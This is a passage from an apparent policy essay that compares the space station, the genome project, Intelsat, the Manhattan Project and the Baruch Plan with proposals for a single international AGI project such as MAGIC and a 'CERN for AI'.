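China never became a partner in the International Space Station. American politicians worried about the theft of missile technology, and since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from working directly with China without special permission. China then built its own station, Tiangong, and has kept crews on it continuously since June 2022. Keeping China out protected American technology to some extent, but it also meant that China developed the whole system independently and has no obligations to the station's partners.

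The partners needed common rules because their modules had to work together. They agreed on a standard docking connection in 2010 and published it so that anyone could build to it. NASA also sets overall safety requirements, which the partners' own rules have to match or exceed. But the partners have sometimes still disagreed about risks. Air has been leaking from a tunnel in a Russian module for several years, and in 2024 the American side of a joint advisory committee reported that NASA and the Russian space agency still disagreed about the cause of the leak and how dangerous it was. As a precaution, the crew kept a hatch closed as much as possible. Members of an AGI project could similarly agree to test every model for deception and then disagree about what a worrying result meant.

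NASA hired SpaceX in 2024 to build a craft that would push the station into the ocean around the start of 2031.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and produced the first reference sequence of human DNA. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan and China took part. The American government officially puts the cost at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, slightly less than planned, and the project finished two years early. It had no treaty or formal votes between countries. Laboratories divided up the chromosomes, and the funders had most of the influence.

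In 1998, a new company called Celera announced that it would sequence the genome in three years for about $300 million, using a faster method, and sell access to its data. The public project responded by moving its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and deciding to produce a rough draft first. Both sides announced their drafts at the White House in June 2000. The public draft covered about 90% of the genome and had many gaps, which the project spent the next three years filling.

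The public genome project sacrificed some quality for speed as soon as a private competitor appeared, much as the race models would predict. This did no lasting harm, because the gaps in the DNA sequence could be filled later. A public AGI project that released an unfinished system to keep up with a company might not have three years to correct it, as the genome project did.

At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the project's leaders agreed on its best-known rule, that laboratories should put new human DNA sequences into public databases every day, usually within 24 hours of producing them. The earlier American rule had allowed six months. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans*. They had shared unpublished data for years because it helped them check each other's work and avoid duplicating it.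 Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, then defended daily release for the human genome.

Having one project did not make everyone accept the rule. Some scientists feared that early release would spread poor data or let other people publish first, and government policies in Germany, Japan and France conflicted with it. The rule prevailed because the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90% of the human sequencing, so countries that wanted to stay in the project had to make exceptions to their own policies. Even then, Maxson Jones and colleagues describe the principles as aspirational and flexible in practice, and the project kept revising them until 2003 to protect scientists' credit for their work.

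An alignment method might spread through a multinational project in much the same way. A small group would have tried it first, it would help its users, and the main funders would insist on it. Daily release was also easy to check, because anyone could see in the database whether a laboratory had deposited its sequences. Checking whether a team had trained a model in the agreed way would take much more work.

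Celera never had to follow the rule. It combined the public project's data with its own, so the rule helped a competitor that shared much less in return.

### Is the genome project a better model for AI than nuclear weapons?

Some writers think that AI policy should follow the example of the genome project rather than that of nuclear weapons. *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* (Coral, 2024) criticises the heads of AI companies for comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the risk of nuclear war. It argues that this comparison leads people to hoard access to AI and think only about reducing risk, when universities, national laboratories and companies around the world should be working together on its benefits.

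Real World Data Science's *An AI for humanity* (2023) makes a related case for public investment. It compares OpenAI with Celera because both started fairly open and became more closed, and it recalls that the press mocked the idea that a public project could compete with a company. It credits the genome project with nearly $1 trillion in economic impact for an investment of about $4 billion. That estimate warrants caution because it counts a whole industry's activity, some of which would have developed without the project.

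There is better evidence that openness was worthwhile. The economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first and temporarily kept under its own legal restrictions with genes that had always been public. The restrictions reduced later research and product development by roughly 20 to 30%. The genome project also resembles AI more than the bomb project does in some ways, because its product was information with many civilian uses and a private company was competing to own it.

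But the comparison fails on safety. Publishing a DNA sequence gives researchers a description of something that already exists, and no single reader can use it to do immediate, large-scale harm. A frontier model's weights can be run, so a single reader could use them to attack other people's computers. Coral is right that a policy concerned only with danger would waste much of AI's value, but that isn't a reason to release a dangerous model at all, let alone daily.

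The genome project is a good model for sharing safety tests, reports of failures and many alignment methods. These are more like DNA sequences than model weights, because they become more useful as more developers have them. It would be worth copying the project's publication rule and requiring every developer to publish such results quickly, with the backing of whoever controls the funding or the computing power. This would not require a single AI project, and the genome project itself was not strictly a single project.

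### Why the United States shared its satellites

Intelsat is a closer precedent for an AGI project than the others, because its product was valuable from the start and it had a near-monopoly for over a decade. The United States could have built the system alone, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the country chose not to.

In 1960, the telephone company AT&T told the American regulator that it planned a global satellite system. AT&T wanted to use medium-altitude satellites. These move across the sky, so the system would need many of them, and expensive ground stations to track them. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. The American government wanted to reach those countries before the Soviet Union did, and it wanted a quick victory in the space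 race. Its armed forces preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the Earth and can work with simple, even portable, ground stations.

Congress therefore created a private company, Comsat, in 1962 to build a global system with other nations. The President appointed three of its fifteen directors. American officials had done little planning for the international side by then, but they soon decided to negotiate only with the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia. They left out the United Nations because they expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand one vote each. The Europeans considered building a rival system but found they lacked the technology.

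The parties signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress acted. Comsat launched the first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965, and Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. ITER's members took longer to make their reactor's parts fit together. Intelsat was faster partly because Comsat alone managed the work and had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed.

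### How Intelsat divided money, work and votes

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists Intelsat's nineteen founding participants, each with a quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The United States had 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and the Vatican 0.05%. The founders estimated that the system would cost $200 million, so the American share was $122 million.

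Quotas for countries that joined later could not exceed 17% in total, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room. Even if newcomers took the full 17%, the United States would keep about 50.6% (61% × 0.83), still a majority, and could always block a decision.

The United States could not always pass a decision with its own votes. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellites, the budget and the general standards for ground stations, needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed some European support. If the members had not agreed within 60 days on certain urgent matters, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply, so the Europeans could delay the system but not stop it. In practice, according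 to Forethought, the members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat also divided the work less rigidly than ITER does. It bought from whoever offered the best combination of quality, price and delivery. The managers had to spread contracts among members, in rough proportion to their quotas, only when bids were comparable. Inventions made under the contracts were free for every member to use in the system.

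The Europeans accepted American control because it was temporary. The interim agreements committed all parties to negotiate permanent ones, and the Europeans expected to have better technology by then, which would give them more bargaining power. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. Its text is in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981).

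| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, with a floor of about 50.6% | No more than 40% |
| What a major decision needed | The American votes plus 12.5 points | Two-thirds of the votes and at least four governors, or all but three governors |
| Who could block one | The United States alone | The United States with three other governors |
| Who managed the system | Comsat | Comsat for six years, then Intelsat's own staff |

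Under the permanent agreement, each member's share depended on how much it used the satellites, so the American share fell as other countries made more calls. By the late 1990s, Comsat owned about a fifth of Intelsat. The United States had given up long-term control in exchange for speed and the power to make the early choices, especially the choice to use geostationary satellites. This was sensible for satellites because members could revise the early choices later. With AGI, the country in control during the first few years might be able to make its control permanent, so its allies would have much less reason to rely on a promise to renegotiate.

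### How Intelsat restrained its competitors

The interim agreements set out the aim of a "single global commercial communications satellite system", but no article forbids members from building another. Forethought nevertheless reports that regional systems were off limits in those years. The United States could enforce this informally because it had the only rockets its allies could use. When France and West Germany wanted to launch their Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, the American government agreed only if the satellites were not used commercially. The Europeans complied and also built their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

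American control over rockets resembles the control that the United States and its allies now have over advanced AI chips. Control over rockets held back competitors for several years, but it also gave them a strong reason to develop a substitute.

The permanent agreement replaced the informal restraint with a procedure. A member that planned a separate system for international public services had to consult Intelsat first, to avoid technical interference and "significant economic harm". Intelsat then had six months to give a non-binding recommendation. For domestic systems, members had to consult only about technical interference, and systems built solely for national security were exempt.

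The rule was stronger in practice than on paper, because many of Intelsat's shareholders also decided who could operate satellite services in their countries. *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (US General Accounting Office, 1996) reports complaints from rival companies that some countries licensed ground stations only if they used Intelsat's satellites, while others charged very high tariffs or refused access to radio frequencies. The American regulator also kept new satellite companies out of the ordinary telephone business for years to protect Intelsat from economic harm.

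Hecker (2005), in *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry*, calls Intelsat an international monopoly. The monopoly was never complete. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, though it stayed small. Domestic systems appeared in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. In 1984, President Reagan determined that international competition was in the American national interest, and a private company, PanAmSat, began launching satellites in 1988.

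The most damaging competition came from fibre-optic cables, which Intelsat's rules on competing satellites did not cover. Signals take about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and down again, which causes delays and echoes in telephone calls that cables avoid. According to GAO, cables served 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996. An AGI project that banned training runs above a certain size could also face competition that its rules did not cover if somebody found a way to build AGI with less computing.

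### Who enforced the ground-station standards?

Intelsat owned the satellites, but its members and their telephone companies built the ground stations that communicated with them. A badly designed station would have affected other users too. A less sensitive dish needs a stronger signal from the satellite, which leaves less power for everyone else, and a badly aimed transmitter interferes with neighbouring satellites.

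Under Intelsat's interim agreements, no ground station could use the satellites without the governing committee's approval. The committee considered each station's technical characteristics, the recommendations of the international telecommunications bodies and any general standards of its own. Its original standard called for a dish about 30 metres across. The permanent agreement kept the approvals and added procedures to verify and monitor how stations performed once they were in service. By 1996, when GAO counted 139 member countries and 24 satellites, Intelsat had an extensive worldwide network of approved stations.

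Of the five projects, Intelsat is the best evidence that a single project can get a technical method adopted everywhere. Members followed its standard because a station that failed it could not connect, and there was no other global system to connect to. A single AGI project could use its computing power the same way by refusing to run any model that had not passed the required safety tests.

The standard also had advantages that an alignment method may lack. Engineers could measure a dish's sensitivity directly, and a dish that passed would not behave differently when nobody was testing it. A country that met the standard got better telephone service. The governors could also approve non-standard stations, and Intelsat later introduced standards for smaller, cheaper dishes as its satellites became more powerful. Intelsat could experiment with exceptions because a bad ground station might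 spoil some telephone calls but would not endanger its neighbours' lives.

The whole world, however, got one satellite design. Geostationary satellites were a good choice for reaching poorer countries, but they added a delay to every long-distance call Intelsat carried, and no competing satellite network was allowed to offer callers something better.

### From treaty organisation to private company

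By the 1990s, both Intelsat and its competitors were complaining about its special status. Competitors objected that it was immune from lawsuits, often paid no tax and was regulated by its own shareholders. Intelsat's members complained that they had to serve every country at the same prices and that decisions took too long. With the Cold War over, the United States also cared less about using satellites to win friends abroad.

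In July 2001, Intelsat transferred almost all its assets to a private company based in Bermuda, and its members received shares in proportion to their investments. A small intergovernmental body remained to monitor the company's public-service obligations. Hecker told Congress in spring 2005 that four private investment firms had completed their purchase of the company that January. In July 2025, SES, a Luxembourg satellite operator that once competed with Intelsat, completed its purchase of the company for a reported $3.1 billion (SES, 2025). The combined company operates nearly 30 satellites in medium Earth orbit, which AT&T had wanted to use in 1960.

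Forethought treats Intelsat as proof that a multinational project can build a technology of commercial and strategic importance and achieve its aims. Intelsat did connect the world within five years, and the United States gained the influence it wanted. But governments kept their most sensitive military communications on separate systems that the agreement did not cover, so Intelsat never had to share the technology that mattered most for war. Forethought acknowledges that AGI would be more important militarily and suggests limiting full technical access to a few close allies. That would make the project easier to start, but it would also give the excluded countries more reason to build their own.

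### How exclusive were the five projects?

| Project | Official cost | Who decided | Rivals | Common rules | How it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | About 1.2 billion francs a year | One vote per member | Free to compete; the largest closed | Safety rules on its own site | Running |
| ITER | No agreed total; €5 billion added in 2024 | Unanimity or weighted votes | Free to compete | French nuclear safety law | Full operation planned for 2039 |
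| Space station | About €100 billion | Consensus, led by NASA | China kept out; built its own | Docking standard and safety requirements | Due to end around 2031 |
| Genome project | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | The main funders | Celera competed | Daily release of data | Finished in 2003 |
| Intelsat | $200 million at the start | Votes weighted by use | Restrained until the 1980s | Ground-station standards | Private since 2001 |

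MAGIC would ban the same work outside the project, and none of these projects had such a ban. Intelsat came closest, but its near-monopoly depended on the United States, which controlled the rockets and held the largest share. After an American president decided that competition would serve the country better, the restraint on competitors lasted only a few more years. An exclusive AGI project would have to survive the same change of policy by its leading member, with far more money and military power at stake.

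The projects could enforce common rules without being the only ones in their field. Genome laboratories released their data daily while Celera was competing with them, and ITER obeys the French regulator although its members are free to build other reactors. In each case, somebody controlled the funding, site or satellites that the members needed and could withhold them from anyone who broke the rules. A single AGI project that controlled its members' computing power could therefore probably get them to use an alignment method even if it had rivals.

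Those rivals could still ignore the method, as Celera ignored the data rules. None of the five projects offers a precedent for making rivals adopt a method.

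## What do the Manhattan Project and the Baruch Plan show?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, merged the work of several allied countries under American control. It is the main precedent for a national or allied AGI project. Eleven months after the first bomb test, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given all dangerous nuclear work to one world authority. The plan failed, but it is the main precedent for a global AGI project.

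### How several bomb programmes became one

Britain started first. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, when others had assumed tons. By July 1941, a British committee had concluded that a bomb might take as little as two years. That October, President Roosevelt committed the United States to a larger effort and suggested to Winston Churchill that the two countries might run it jointly. Churchill did not answer until December, and the programmes stayed separate.

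Within a year, the Americans were ahead. The US Army took over their work in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. That July, John Anderson, the British minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's early research was a "dwindling asset" and that Britain should merge its programme with the American one while it still had something to contribute. By the end of the year, the Americans were withholding most of what they knew. British officials estimated that a separate British programme would take 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and would probably finish too late to affect the war in Europe.

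Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) that neither the United States nor Britain would use the bomb against the other, and that each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or tell third parties about it. Scientists working on the same problem would share everything, but sharing information about large plants would need special arrangements. Britain gave up any commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work, but it met only eight times in two years, and Groves ran the project.

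Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) estimate in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion at the time, or $48 billion in 2011 dollars. It employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing would match the project's cost in about two years, even after adjusting for inflation since 2011.

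The Manhattan Project is a partial answer to the worry that a single developer would rely entirely on one approach. It enriched uranium by three methods and also made plutonium. When its physicists found in 1944 that their simpler bomb design wouldn't work with plutonium, they switched to a harder one they had already begun to study. But the managers paid for several approaches because any of them might turn out to be the fastest way to a bomb. A single AGI project would have less reason to pay for several alignment methods if it believed one was good enough.

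Secrecy also meant that the project had to judge its own risks. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that this was practically impossible, but no independent scientist could check their work before the first test. By contrast, CERN's critics could read its argument about black holes.

### What Britain got from the merger

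In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill signed another note at Hyde Park. In the text, which the State Department later published, they promised "full collaboration" on military and commercial uses after Japan's defeat, unless both countries agreed to end it. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials couldn't find their copy. Someone had apparently filed it with naval papers, perhaps because the project's British code name, Tube Alloys, sounded like a term for boiler parts.

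In November 1945, President Truman signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. An internal State Department memorandum by Arneson, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes how this cooperation broke down. Britain wanted help with building plutonium reactors. Truman replied that he had understood the promise to cover only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise. American officials worried about putting such reactors in a country so exposed to attack, and feared that a new agreement might upset the negotiations at the United Nations. British Prime Minister Clement Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium supplies, which benefited them, but much less on information, which would mainly benefit Britain.

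Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred allies from receiving restricted nuclear information. Members of Congress didn't know about the Hyde Park note or the Quebec Agreement, although a Soviet spy had reported the agreement's details to Moscow 16 days after it was signed. When the law took effect, British scientists lost access to papers they had written. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952.

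Britain recovered some access when it had uranium to trade. By late 1947, it held more than it could use, while the American programme was short. According to Arneson, the United States reopened talks partly to get this stockpile. Under the deal that followed in January 1948, the Americans got most of the available ore, and the two countries exchanged information in nine agreed areas. Britain also lost its right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. Much fuller cooperation returned in 1958, after Britain had tested hydrogen bombs.

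An ally that joined an American AGI project could expect similar treatment. A president's promise might not survive a change of president or bind Congress, particularly if Congress had never seen it. An ally would be safer with a public treaty and an act of Congress, and safer still if it supplied something the project kept needing, such as the Dutch machines that make advanced chips. Expertise gives an ally little leverage because the leading partner may need it only once. Britain kept the knowledge its scientists had gained, which later helped it build a bomb, but staff who returned from an AGI project without the model's weights or the computing power might not be able to build AGI at home.

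### What the monopoly bought

The United States first tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years. In September 1944, the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years, while Groves usually said it would take them twenty.

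Zaidi and Dafoe explain that Groves's estimate prevailed because he controlled the secret information and could dismiss his critics as uninformed, and because secrecy rules prevented some who disagreed from making their case. Groves was also counting on a near-monopoly of raw materials. He claimed in December 1945 that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of the world's uranium output, and he thought the Soviet Union would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use its own low-grade ore. The Soviet Union found enough uranium anyway. American control over AI chips is weaker than the control Groves claimed over uranium, so it may not hold back a determined state for long either.

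Spies helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb, and historians often estimate that they saved it a year or two. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the project's Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, passed on details of the bomb, so merging with Britain had brought in a spy as well as expertise. The Americans also released some useful information themselves. Groves approved the publication of a semi-technical history of the project in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian.

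The nuclear monopoly gave the United States less power than one might expect. The country had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 at the end of 1948. Secrecy was so tight that a war plan of January 1946 called for 196. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, became more willing to cooperate with the Soviet Union after finding that the bomb didn't help him in negotiations. Some generals and writers called for a preventive war, but the public was tired of fighting, the government didn't know where to strike, and the Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe in response. Overconfidence about the lead also made action seem less urgent. A single AGI project that got ahead would not necessarily use its lead to stop everyone else.

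A single AGI project might not use its lead to slow down. Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards, but hardly anyone else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its bomb two months later. An opinion article in Common Dreams uses this history to argue that racing a rival does not lead to safety in AI.

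The Manhattan Project did not slow down after its original reason for hurrying had gone. This isn't a clean test of what a project does without a rival, because the United States was still fighting Japan and some officials already had the Soviet Union in mind. By then, the project had spent most of its budget and was close to succeeding, which would also be true of an AGI project when a pause mattered most.

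### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to discuss control of the bomb with the Soviet Union before an arms race began. Churchill thought this brought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Serious planning for international control started only after Hiroshima made the bomb public.

In January 1946, the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission, and Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, to prepare an American policy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, led the committee's technical advisers and wrote most of their report, which they finished in March.

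The Acheson-Lilienthal report started from the view that inspection alone would fail. If countries ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would constantly have to judge whether a legal plant was secretly making material for weapons. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would work as follows:

1. The authority would own the world's uranium and thorium and run all mining, refining and other work that could lead to a bomb.
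2. It would do its own research, including research on weapons, so that its staff could recognise new dangers.
3. It would supply countries with fuel treated to be useless in bombs, and would license and inspect their civilian reactors.
4. It would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that nobody would gain a decisive advantage by seizing the plants on its own territory.
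5. Information would change hands in stages, followed by plants, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

Public ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise. If the authority alone had been allowed to mine uranium, an inspector who found another mine would not have had to prove what its owner intended. An exclusive AGI project would have the same advantage, since any other training run above the agreed limit would be a violation whatever its purpose. The authority would also have been the only organisation that had to adopt safety methods in the most dangerous plants. This plan is the closest historical precedent for MAGIC.

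The third step depended on "denaturing" nuclear fuel. Oppenheimer hoped that adding another isotope would make the fuel unusable in bombs but not in reactors. The report acknowledged that a country could reverse this with enough effort, and other scientists soon criticised the plan for relying on it. The method never worked well enough to separate civilian from military uses. An AGI treaty that relied on an unproven alignment method would have the same weakness.

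### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and made the plan tougher and friendlier to business. In his speech to the United Nations commission on 14 June 1946, he described "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

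| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The authority owns and runs them | Private industry runs them under licence or inspection | Countries keep them |
| Plants that could make bombs | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them and promise not to make bombs |
| Early steps | Countries share information in stages | The authority surveys Soviet resources | Countries ban the bomb |
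| American bombs | Given up at the end | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months |
| Violations | Early warning lets other countries respond | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes violators under its own law, and the veto stays |

The order of the steps was a problem that better drafting could not easily solve. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its secret research and its unknown uranium reserves, and that Baruch wanted it to reveal both first. The United States could then have abandoned the plan with the information and kept its bombs. *Pravda* asked why the Americans would be free to go on making bombs for most of the process. The Gromyko Plan had the opposite fault, because the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building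 a bomb.

Inspection was dangerous for the Soviet Union, the weaker side, because inspectors thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet programme would also have found the targets for an American attack. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any arrangement could have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. Soviet officials also expected the United States to control the new authority in practice, since it and its allies dominated the United Nations.

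Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto instead. Each permanent member of the Security Council could block its decisions, and Baruch insisted that none should be able to block punishment for nuclear violations. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this was irrelevant, because the only real punishment for a great power that broke the agreement would be war, and other countries could go to war without the Council's permission. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto on punishment was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

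The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions ended the plan because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their bomb programmes throughout the negotiations, and the United States had tested two bombs in the Pacific within six weeks of Baruch's speech.

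### Was either side sincere?

Many historians think that by mid-1946 neither the American nor the Soviet government expected an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's view that Baruch may have designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy", and Gregg Herken's view that Baruch gave up on international control once the Soviet Union rejected his terms. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that the Soviet Union presented its own plan as propaganda, and perhaps also to learn about the American programme. After Hiroshima, Stalin had fully committed himself to building a bomb. David Holloway quotes Gromyko, who reflected forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up.

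In 1972, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* judged the plan more favorably, calling it "an early, serious attempt" at control. That is a fair description of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which seems to have been written in the belief that it could work, but it fits the negotiations less well. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the original report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, so Baruch's emphasis on punishment changed the proposal's character as well as its details.

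Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, any one of which would have been enough. They think a clearer and better-informed process probably wouldn't have saved it. Agreement would have needed very different conditions, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, or two sides with similar military power. The last condition is mildly encouraging for AI. The United States and China are much closer in capability than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946, which makes it easier to imagine a bargain in which both give up the same things at the same time.

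Zaidi and Dafoe also draw the more hopeful lesson that a radical plan can become official policy surprisingly quickly. International control would not have got so far without the hard-headed officials who supported it alongside idealists. But some of these officials wanted to please the public or protect their department's influence, and they dropped the idea when relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Supporters of an AGI treaty should therefore expect a brief opportunity and have a detailed plan ready, including an order of steps that leaves neither side exposed. Because this is one episode, and a single shock might have changed its course, Zaidi and Dafoe advise readers to learn more from how people made decisions than from the outcome.

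### How well does the analogy fit AI?

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear weapons have become the dominant analogy for AI, and that the comparison misdirects policy by obscuring the real dangers. American officials have used it to promote a government programme to race for advanced AI. Gibbons points out that only the president can order an American nuclear launch, and its effects would be immediate, whereas the head of an AI company can release a model to the public, which many different people may later misuse. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of such a release. Gibbons does think the analogy is valid as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility, and she wants the government to create time to deal with the threats.

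Ownership is another large difference. The American government paid for the Manhattan Project and could reorganise it at will. According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, the state has gone from owner to "mere tenant" of private companies in AI. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) blames private profit and risky finance for driving the AI race, and repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A government that merged today's AI companies would have to deal with their shareholders and lenders as well as their engineers.

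The bomb's builders also had a clear goal. Physicists understood fission before the project began, and a successful test would be obvious to everyone present. AI developers do not agree on what counts as AGI, and nobody has a comparable test for whether a model is aligned. Members of a single AGI project could therefore disagree about whether they had finished, or whether it was safe to go on.

AI is also much more useful in ordinary life than nuclear technology was in 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal report could propose taking over every uranium mine because few businesses depended on uranium. Banks, hospitals and software companies already use AI, so a similar takeover would disrupt far more of the economy.

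AGI would also be easier to copy than the atomic bomb. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, but the Soviets still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A monopoly on AGI might end within hours if somebody stole the weights.

Inspectors can count chips and find large data centres, as they could count mines and enrichment plants, but it is harder to tell what the chips are doing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from arms control, starting with the 1963 dispute over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside, and went on testing underground. An AI agreement might similarly limit what is easiest to see, such as the size of data centres,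 while research on more efficient training continued out of sight.

The best reply to Gibbons is that most of these differences make the nuclear case more useful as a warning. Governments could not agree to share control of a weapon that needed rare ore, enormous factories and visible tests, and they will probably find it harder to agree to share control of software that companies already sell. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country has enough to retaliate, and that there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being an advantage. It would therefore be risky to assume that the great powers could race first and agree on limits later, as the United States and the Soviet Union eventually did.

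This reply defends the analogy as evidence about how governments bargain, but it doesn't justify copying nuclear institutions. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than pursuing international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Britain's experience supports them, since a domestic American law ended the partnership.

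## What designs for a single AGI project have been proposed?

The Baruch Plan failed partly because of disagreement over who would control the new atomic authority. People who have designed a single AGI project since 2023 face the same problem, and their proposals range from one world laboratory to a private company in which almost anyone could buy shares.

### MAGIC, the world's only laboratory

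The MAGIC proposal of 2023 would give one institution the sole right to train advanced AI anywhere in the world. Any country could join by signing a treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might champion the project with a few supporters, who would have to promise early on that everyone else could join.

Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse training runs that exceed a set limit on computing power. They would verify one another's compliance, perhaps by inspecting hardware. They would also stop exporting advanced chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Members would have to keep lowering the limit as better algorithms got more capability from the same computing power.

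MAGIC would train its own models, starting with systems about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and would try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Nobody understands the inner workings of today's large models well enough for such a proof, so MAGIC would look for designs with known limits. One candidate is "cognitive emulation", which imitates the steps of human reasoning so that people can predict what a system will do. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence for such designs, and that such systems couldn't compete with ordinary models that had more computing power. The plan therefore depends on banning others from building those models.

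The laboratory would be in a neutral country such as Singapore and have no internet connection. Staff would face lifestyle monitoring, prison for leaking secrets and a ban on similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single site might slow safety research, and mention as an alternative a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction.

Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines. A country could join the moratorium and receive these benefits without seeing the most sensitive research.

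Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest a second, lower limit, above which national authorities would monitor and audit training runs. *Taking control* proposes a stricter rule, under which companies could train models between the two limits only if they first gave MAGIC, or a regulator it had certified, evidence that the models would be safe. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", a system for halting training or withdrawing a model in an emergency, and governments would rehearse using it. The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is roughly the amount of computation used to train the 2023 version of ChatGPT, so today it would rule out training chatbots like those people use every day.

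Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility and did not work out the laws that would enforce the ban. They also proposed no voting rule and did not say who would judge a proof of safety. *Taking control* says only that MAGIC's researchers and world leaders would need "compelling affirmative evidence" before going further. These are large gaps for an organisation that would have no competitors and no outside experts who could test its work.

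### Two versions of "CERN for AI"

Brundage would build a project out of the existing companies. A small coalition of companies and countries would begin by cooperating on security and pool more of its work as it grew. The United States would ideally lead. Its partners in the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) would join early, along with the countries that dominate the chip supply chain. Brundage hopes every country would eventually take part, and thinks the members couldn't put off the question of China for long.

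The work would proceed in four overlapping steps:

1. Members develop chips and data centres secure enough to keep even a hostile state from stealing model weights.
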